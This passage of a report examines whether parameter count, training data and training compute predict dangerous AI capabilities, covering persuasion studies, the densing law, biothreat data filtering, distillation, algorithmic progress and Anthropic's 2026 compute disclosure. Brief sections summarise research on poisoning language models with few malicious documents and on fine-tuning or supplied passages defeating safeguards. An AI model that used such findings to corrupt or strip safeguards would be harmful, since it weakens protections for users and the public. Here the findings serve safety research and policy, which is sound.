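| The same method applied to closed models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
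| Tailoring the argument to the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The most informative comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025 and the researchers believed to be equal in scale. The newer version gained more from post-training than the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. It also outperformed xAI's Grok-3, which used an estimated 12 times as much pretraining compute.

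In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The evidence is Llama 3.1 8B, whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. But ordinary fine-tuning on successful conversations produced no significant gain. The improvement came when the small model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and a second model, a version of GPT-4o, chose among them. The complete system therefore contained a large model and used at least 12 times as much compute to write each reply. The result is good evidence that someone can build a strong persuader around a small model, but weaker evidence that 8 billion parameters are enough.

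Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive when the model made more checkable claims. Prompting or post-training can increase the number of such claims without a larger model, which helps explain why scale is not the main influence on persuasiveness. The claims also tended to become less accurate as their number rose. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

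The effect of a prompt varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. An instruction to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people supporting the assigned side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Because these developers do not publish parameter counts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the ranking is due to size.

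A general capability index may predict persuasiveness better than model size does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion, and finds that reasoning models are especially effective. This is compatible with the weak effect of scale among commercial models, because general capability also depends on post-training.

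The slopes in the two Hackenburg studies are 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters and 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the different units may explain part of the gap. If a developer increases parameters and text in proportion, ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute, so the 2.9-point slope becomes about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the other study's 1.6. If the amount of text stays fixed, as it roughly did within most model families in the single-message study, compute grows in proportion to parameters and the slope is 2.9 on either axis. The studies also differed in audience and format, so the match between 1.5 and 1.6 could be a coincidence.

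### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks, called experts. The number of parameters active for each token therefore determines the computation per token, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs.

Two models can rank in opposite orders by total and active parameters. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many total parameters as the dense Llama 3.1 405B, but only a quarter as many active ones. The choice of count also affects the persuasion forecast above, because the single-message study used active parameters. Kimi K3's total count is nearly the 3 trillion used in the extrapolation, but its active count of 104 billion is within the range the study covered.

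Whether total or active parameter count better predicts capability seems to depend on the capability. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested open models on 1,400 factual questions, from national capitals to the research fields of obscure scientists. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who re-ran Li's analysis for a forum post, report that total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in scores among mixture-of-experts models, against 51% for active parameters. A plausible reason is that a rarely used expert can still store facts, and the router can select it when those facts are needed.

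Performance on tasks that require a model to act seems to track active parameters more closely than total parameters. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family as agents in 11 languages. The largest, with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, scored best on average, but a mid-sized dense model rivalled it, performing far better than its total parameter count would suggest. However, this evidence comes from only a few models in one family, and total size may still help, since the largest model scored best.

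If this split holds up, a chart of hazardous biological knowledge should probably use total parameters, and a chart of hacking by agents should use active parameters. GLM-5.2 outperformed DeepSeek V4-Pro on the simulated corporate network, which looks less surprising when comparing active parameters. V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as GLM-5.2 but only about a fifth more active ones.

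Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how much data it was trained on. Li used factual recall to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's code had raised small models' scores by counting negative results as zero. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though Benjamin and Lawrence don't put much trust in that figure either. A several-fold error is enough to move a model most of the way across many of the charts discussed here.

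### The densing law

Even an exact parameter count loses its meaning over time, because developers keep getting more capability into models of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with what they call capability density:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

A model's density is its effective size, N̂(S), divided by its actual number of parameters, N. Effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to match the model's score, S, on a set of benchmarks. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3.

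To find N̂, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models and estimated how their error on the benchmark answers depended on their size and amount of training text. They then used stronger open models to relate that error to benchmark scores. Reversing both steps converts a score into an effective size. They applied the method to 29 open models that had only been pretrained, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density doubled every 3.3 months.

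Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version of the work, which estimates that density doubled every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. At that pace, density rises almost elevenfold a year, so a model with about 9 billion parameters would match a 100-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The models below a fixed parameter threshold would therefore become more capable every year.

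Better methods account for only part of that growth. The definition's reference model is trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more text. By Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like Llama 3 8B, has the same loss as one with about 81 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The extra text alone gives it a density of about 10, equal to nearly a year of progress on the densing trend. The law's constants come from older models, so this figure is rough, but smaller models appear to be catching up partly because they are trained on more data.

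Another weakness is that the largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of most models in the study is an extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models they chose.

The densing law may not hold for some kinds of knowledge. If factual recall followed it, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 0.0117 a month for models of the same size, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Li found a change of −0.0010, with an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0008, for open models from 2023 to April 2026. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the test with several controls, and the result held each time. They interpret this as a limit on the law rather than a refutation, because small models improved greatly at tasks such as programming over the same period. A network can learn a shorter general method for solving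 problems, but no such method gives it the founding year of an obscure university.

Smaller and smaller models may become dangerous through their skill at finding software flaws, while detailed recall of the biological literature may still require larger ones. This is only an inference from general tests, and a search tool can supply facts that a small model lacks.

Parameter count is most useful for comparing models from one family that share the same data and post-training, except on tasks where larger models do worse. It also indicates who can run a model. A small open model can fit on a laptop, where no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. A dangerous capability that once required a model with 400 billion parameters is therefore a bigger problem when it appears in one with 8 billion, even if the highest score hasn't changed. On a chart of scores against size, this change appears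 as the same score further to the left.

### How much text, and which text?

A single axis cannot show both how many tokens a model was trained on and what those tokens are about. A dataset of trillions of tokens can contain almost nothing on virology, while a much smaller one can contain a great deal.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' single-message study, the number of pretraining tokens predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters did. Token counts are also ambiguous because they usually count text again each time it is used in training. Ten trillion tokens can mean ten trillion different tokens or five trillion used twice.

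Results across languages show that the content of training data can limit the benefit of size. *ADAGE* (2026) tested reasoning by analogy in several languages. In Arabic, Google's Gemma 3 models rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70% at 27 billion. In Amharic, the largest reached only 41%, and most models stayed close to guessing at every size. *ADAGE*'s explanation is that the models know too little Amharic for better reasoning to help. An analyst who tested only in Amharic might conclude that size hardly matters. In the Qwen-3.5 results in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the gap between English and the average of the other ten languages was also wider for the largest model (12.7 points) than for the smallest (8.1 points).

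### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

The most direct way to test the effect of training content is to hold everything else constant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They trained one model on the full dataset. For the others, they removed text related to biological threats and kept the token count equal by training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text.

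The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list compiled from biology papers. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. Even with the second check, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

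To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

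On the harder version, the filtered models performed no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, though the gap was smaller. Filtering did not lower their scores on other subjects. A chart of hazardous knowledge against parameters, tokens or training compute would put all of these models at nearly the same horizontal position but at different heights.

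The researchers also tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Some failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models unchanged. This matters for open models, which anyone can modify, because a post-training safeguard may leave knowledge in the model that a user can easily recover, whereas a filtered model never acquired it.

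However, filtering has a serious gap. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A filtered model with a search tool could find and use such a passage itself, although a person with the same tool could often find it unaided. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models worse at using such passages. No combination of defences tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

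The experiment's questions also test only factual knowledge, which is just part of what makes a model dangerous. They don't test whether a model can plan an experiment or help a novice when one goes wrong. Because every model was the same size, the results cannot show whether a much larger one could work out from ordinary biology what the filter removed. If it could, filtering would become less effective as models grow. Hacking skill may be harder to filter out than dangerous biology, since much of it comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

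Removing text worked better than replacing it with falsehoods. The researchers had another model rewrite biology papers with incorrect facts and added the results to the final stage of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models exploit clues in the test. Even a careful record of the topics in the training data can therefore be misleading about what a model has learned from them.

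The content of training data is most useful for predicting gaps in a model's knowledge. If a developer can show that the data contained almost nothing on a subject, evaluators have reason to expect weak recall of it before they run a test. The developer can also change the coverage of that one subject without shrinking the whole model. The prediction of weak recall becomes unreliable once someone gives the model search tools or fine-tunes it on new material, and it depends on records that outsiders rarely see.

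Training data can mislead even when its contents are known, because an analyst can measure one kind of content by its amount or by its share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stayed roughly constant as training sets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A plot of that number is therefore roughly flat, while a plot of the documents' share of the data falls about fortyfold.

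### Distillation

A model can gain abilities from training text that another model wrote. In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions, then trains a "student", usually a smaller model, to reproduce the answers. If the developer controls the teacher, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone.

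In a modest example from persuasion research, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned their open models on 10,000 examples from a dataset of answers written by GPT-4. In a pilot, this brief training made Llama 2 7B as persuasive as the version that Meta had given much more extensive post-training. The fine-tuning did not change the model's parameter count, and the 10,000 short answers were a negligible addition to its training data.

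A student model's training compute also leaves out most of the compute behind what it learns from a teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 1 billion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token and training one takes about 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. The teacher therefore uses about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write the tokens, and the student uses about 5 × 10^19 to train on them. Training the teacher may have taken 10^25 FLOP or more, none of which appears in the student's total. The student's capabilities can therefore increase with little change in its position on any of the training axes.

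Xiao and colleagues compared some models with their distilled or pruned versions (pruning removes parts of a network) and found that the smaller versions usually had lower density than the originals. A smaller model with a tenth of the original's parameters tended to have less than a tenth of its effective size. These comparisons date from 2024 and used general benchmarks, so they do not rule out efficient transfer of one narrow skill.

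A student model also may not learn all of its teacher's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Lee and others that combined distillation with filtered data so that the student would learn the teacher's general abilities but not an unwanted one. The method worked as a proof of concept in models of up to 500 million parameters, against attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps. Two students of the same teacher could therefore have the same parameter and token counts but differ in the capability an evaluator cares about.

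## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

Training compute combines a model's size and its amount of training text in one number, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have based rules on it. The argument for using it is that more compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, lower loss brings greater capability, and greater capability brings greater risk. Heim and Koessler relied on this argument when they called training compute the best tool currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. But some of these steps are better supported than others, and all of them hold less well when the models come from different developers or years.

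### From compute to loss

The link from compute to loss is the firmest, as long as the developer changes nothing except the scale. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law gives the slope of that line. If a developer always splits its compute between parameters and tokens in the way that minimises loss, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as

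L(C) − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 30%. With the published constants, the predicted loss is 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26.

The exponent varies with the training text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in small experiments (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). At that rate, ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss instead of 30%. A developer who changes the training recipe moves to a different line.

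### From loss to capability and risk

Two studies from 2024 supplied much of the early evidence that compute predicts not only loss but also capability. One of them, "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto), used the scores of existing public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in scores across standard benchmarks. Within one model family, a model's position on these dimensions rose linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so the paper restated each model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. It could then predict results on harder tasks, including some agent tasks, from simpler benchmarks.

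"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" by Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute. Scores on many of the benchmarks closely tracked both, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Hazardous knowledge increased with scale, as more capable models correctly answered more questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that could help an attacker.

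The correlation between training compute and dangerous capability depends on how widely the models range in compute. Suppose capability scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and vary between model families by up to 5 points either way at the same compute. Between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, compute adds 40 points, so the correlation is strong. Between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it adds only 3, so a model trained with less compute can easily score higher. Regulators mostly need to compare models near the frontier, where the range is narrow.

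Both studies also cover models built before developers began training at length with reinforcement learning. Newer results on dangerous capabilities agree with them only in part. *FUSE* found that chemical and biological knowledge rose within every commercial model family it tested, but successive models in a family differ in data and post-training as well as compute. In cybersecurity, the best-performing models are closed, and their developers rarely publish training compute. AISI's results on simulated networks therefore rank the models and show how performance changes with the number of tokens a model uses, but not how it changes with training compute.

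When experimenters have controlled training compute, it has sometimes failed to predict dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with nearly identical compute that differed sharply in their knowledge of biological threats, because some were never trained on the relevant text. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of pretraining compute on persuasion among models post-trained by their own developers.

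Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. Heim and Koessler argue that greater capability raises risk not only through misuse but also because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so more is at stake when they fail. But they accept that some high-compute models may pose little danger and that some low-compute models may pose a lot. They would leave part of the risk from low-compute models to rules that do not depend on compute.

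### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute, such as better network designs, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) and cleaner data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated its speed from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

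N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the combined rate is a + b. The researchers concluded that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. Their preferred version of the model gives a halving time of 6.1 months.

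The researchers' overall estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, though no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold, so they judged that added compute had contributed more than better algorithms. They also tried versions of the loss law whose exponents changed over time, and some fitted almost as well. If better algorithms change the exponent, the gain is larger in a large training run than in a small one, and no single halving time describes it.

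Gundlach and colleagues tested this possibility. They first took a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch to the Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

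They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. Extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, the gap grows to 352-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance of parameters and text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers and the better balance of parameters and text, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

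The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, pairing each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved performance as much as using 12 times more compute would, and better models as much as using 3.7 times more. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year, although they may overlap here too. Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text.

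If data is the larger source of progress, a single efficiency rate is even less useful for predicting a particular danger. A better dataset can contain more good code and less virology, which would make a model better at hacking without making it more useful for building a biological weapon.

Estimates based on finished models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used general benchmark scores for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and found that this fell 16- to 60-fold a year. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given benchmark score plausible, but thought this rate overstated algorithmic progress. Post-training contributes to these scores, and a model that catches up can learn from the outputs of the model ahead of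 it.

The table converts these rates into the time it would take for a result that once needed 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9× | 44 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 27 months |
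| MIRI, low | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60× | 7 months |

The rates cover different years and outcomes, so they can all be right. The catch-up rate matters more for dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user does not care whether a model trained with little compute got its skill from pretraining, post-training or a stronger model's answers. It is also the rate at which a fixed compute threshold goes out of date.

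### Effective compute

Effective compute restates training compute in the FLOP of an older, reference method:

C_eff = C × m

The multiplier m is the efficiency gain over the reference method. Suppose a developer trains model A in January 2024 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and model B in January 2026 with 10^25 FLOP. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, it halves three times in those two years, so m is 8. Model B's effective compute is then 8 × 10^25 FLOP at January 2024 efficiency, four times model A's. Model B is therefore to the left of model A on a chart of raw compute but to the right on a chart of effective compute.

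Model B's effective compute depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With a halving time of 22 months, it is 2.1 × 10^25, barely above model A's. With MIRI's lower rate of 16 times a year, it is 2.6 × 10^27. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

Scale-dependent gains cause a deeper problem, since m stops being one number. If the avoidable loss is aC^(−p) with the old method and bC^(−q) with the new one, the multiplier for a training run of size C is

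m(C) = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When the exponents p and q are equal, the multiplier m is the same at every scale. When q is larger, m grows with compute, C. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. For that difference, q needs to be only 11% larger than p. A laboratory that tested the design only in small runs would report almost no gain, even though the gain at full scale is large.

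The choice of reference method can also determine whether algorithms appear to be improving. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in scale, with no change to the algorithm. The efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it stays at 2 relative to an ordinary dense Transformer.

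A simple formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how such a gain can be credited to the wrong cause. Economists often write capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and then estimate A by dividing capability by T. The paper's extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality A is 20 and training compute T is 5. Capability is 5 × 5 = 25, and dividing by T gives an apparent algorithm quality of 5. If the developer doubles T to 10 without changing the algorithms, capability rises to 100 and apparent algorithm quality doubles to 10. An analyst would wrongly report that the algorithms had become twice as good.

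Even a company with complete records can calculate two different efficiency gains for the same methods. In another of Davidson's examples, a developer uses 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2026 model performs as well as a model made with 2025 methods and 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods match 2025 methods using 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The larger figure describes the model the company released, while the smaller one is a better guide to what a competitor could do with the same methods and 10^25 FLOP.

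Davidson thinks the gap between such figures is usually small, because companies probably compare methods only a few months apart. That is reasonable for a company tracking its own progress, but a law's threshold may stand for years, and the gap widens as the reference method ages. Anyone setting a limit in effective compute would have to name the reference method, the scale of the comparison and the test for equal performance. Outsiders would still need a developer's private scaling curves to check its figure.

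### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

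Epoch AI's explanation starts with how developers split compute between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could do as well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

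New post-training methods could explain how a model trained with less compute outperformed GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because of the time and experiments required. Heavy reinforcement learning needs a large supply of good training tasks and many trial runs, which take longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals, including Anthropic, whose models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

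These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. A threshold based on the final run excludes the compute used in the experiments that made that run efficient.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then drive up total training compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The same arithmetic undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining. Leaving out post-training made little difference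 when it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, but would halve the recorded total once the two stages were equal.

GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it seemed. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of those runs produced models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Even before GPT-5, the model trained with the most compute was no longer the most capable.

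### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the first direct evidence of how far this had gone. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. According to McCandlish, the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

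McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and said progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considered compute essential, but argued that regulation should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. According to McCandlish, such a threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

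Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures. Developers usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a competitive downside.

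Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses on the same day, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further than McCandlish, saying that a developer that put no limit on the speed of its internal research might in the future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

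The statement omits much of what an analyst would need to put Claude on a compute chart, including the models' names, their compute totals and how far below the line they fell. "Most" could refer mainly to small and medium-sized models, plus a few frontier models. A model may also have led the field at its release in February but fallen well behind by November.

The statement also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear whether the figure includes the compute that other models used to write training data. If Anthropic built one release by training an earlier one further, the total also depends on whether the earlier model's compute counts again. As Heim and Koessler noted, there is no standard method for settling such questions. A twofold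 difference in accounting could put the same model above or below the threshold.

### What outside analysts concluded

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of closed models from their prices and hardware, gave revised guesses in a reply to backslashN. Nesov thinks the models under 10^26 FLOP probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. McCandlish's wording is consistent with this. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so it would not count towards the 2026 total either way.

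Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion and 60. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

for the old guess and

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

for the new one. One sentence from Anthropic thus moved a careful outside estimate by a factor of four and carried it across the 10^26 line. Nesov's estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. The new guess assumes that Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which a chip performs about half as many operations per second. A FLOP count does not record that precision, so equal counts can represent different amounts of chip time.

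If Opus 4.6 is among the models under the line, it used at most 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024 that is far behind today's frontier. In that case, added compute can explain only a small part of the difference in capability between them.

backslashN was more worried about what the disclosure means for international agreements. Some proposals would slow AI development by monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, called Plan A, would even make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that only monitored clusters could use them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers assumed, smaller and unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

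Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Matching Fable 5 today would then take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These estimates are uncertain enough that they could easily be revised, as the Opus estimate was. But even if they are right, another threefold gain would let developers match Fable 5 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

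### Within a generation and across developers

Meta's Llama models allow a small test of what compute still predicts, because Meta published their sizes and how much data it trained them on. It trained the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. The table pairs each model's compute, estimated with 6ND, with its score on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Index score |
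|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 114 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 123 |

Within each generation, models trained with more compute score higher. Across generations, compute tracks scores better than parameter count does. For example, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B used similar amounts of training compute and have similar scores, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

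The slope is less consistent across generations. A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 16 more points in Llama 2 but only about 7 in Llama 3. Applying the Llama 2 slope to Llama 3 8B gives a predicted score of 131 for Llama 3 70B, which is 8 points too high. With two models in each generation and several points of uncertainty in each score, the difference in slopes is only suggestive. Still, it supports using compute to predict which of two models in the same generation will be stronger, and using new tests to measure by how much.

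A developer that plans a larger run with the same data, methods and post-training has good reason to expect a more capable model before training starts. This gives it time to prepare tests and security for dangerous capabilities. But the prediction is about general capability, and it can fail for a specific hazard if the developer has filtered out the relevant text or if the skill comes mainly from post-training.

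Training compute is a much less reliable guide to capability when the models come from different developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company can keep its better algorithms and data from spreading to the rest of the industry. Two companies with equal compute can then have very different models, and outsiders cannot calculate the difference because the methods that cause it are secret. Comparisons between generations of a single company's models have the same problem. It can appear within a month, as it did between DeepSeek-V3 and the more capable DeepSeek-R1.

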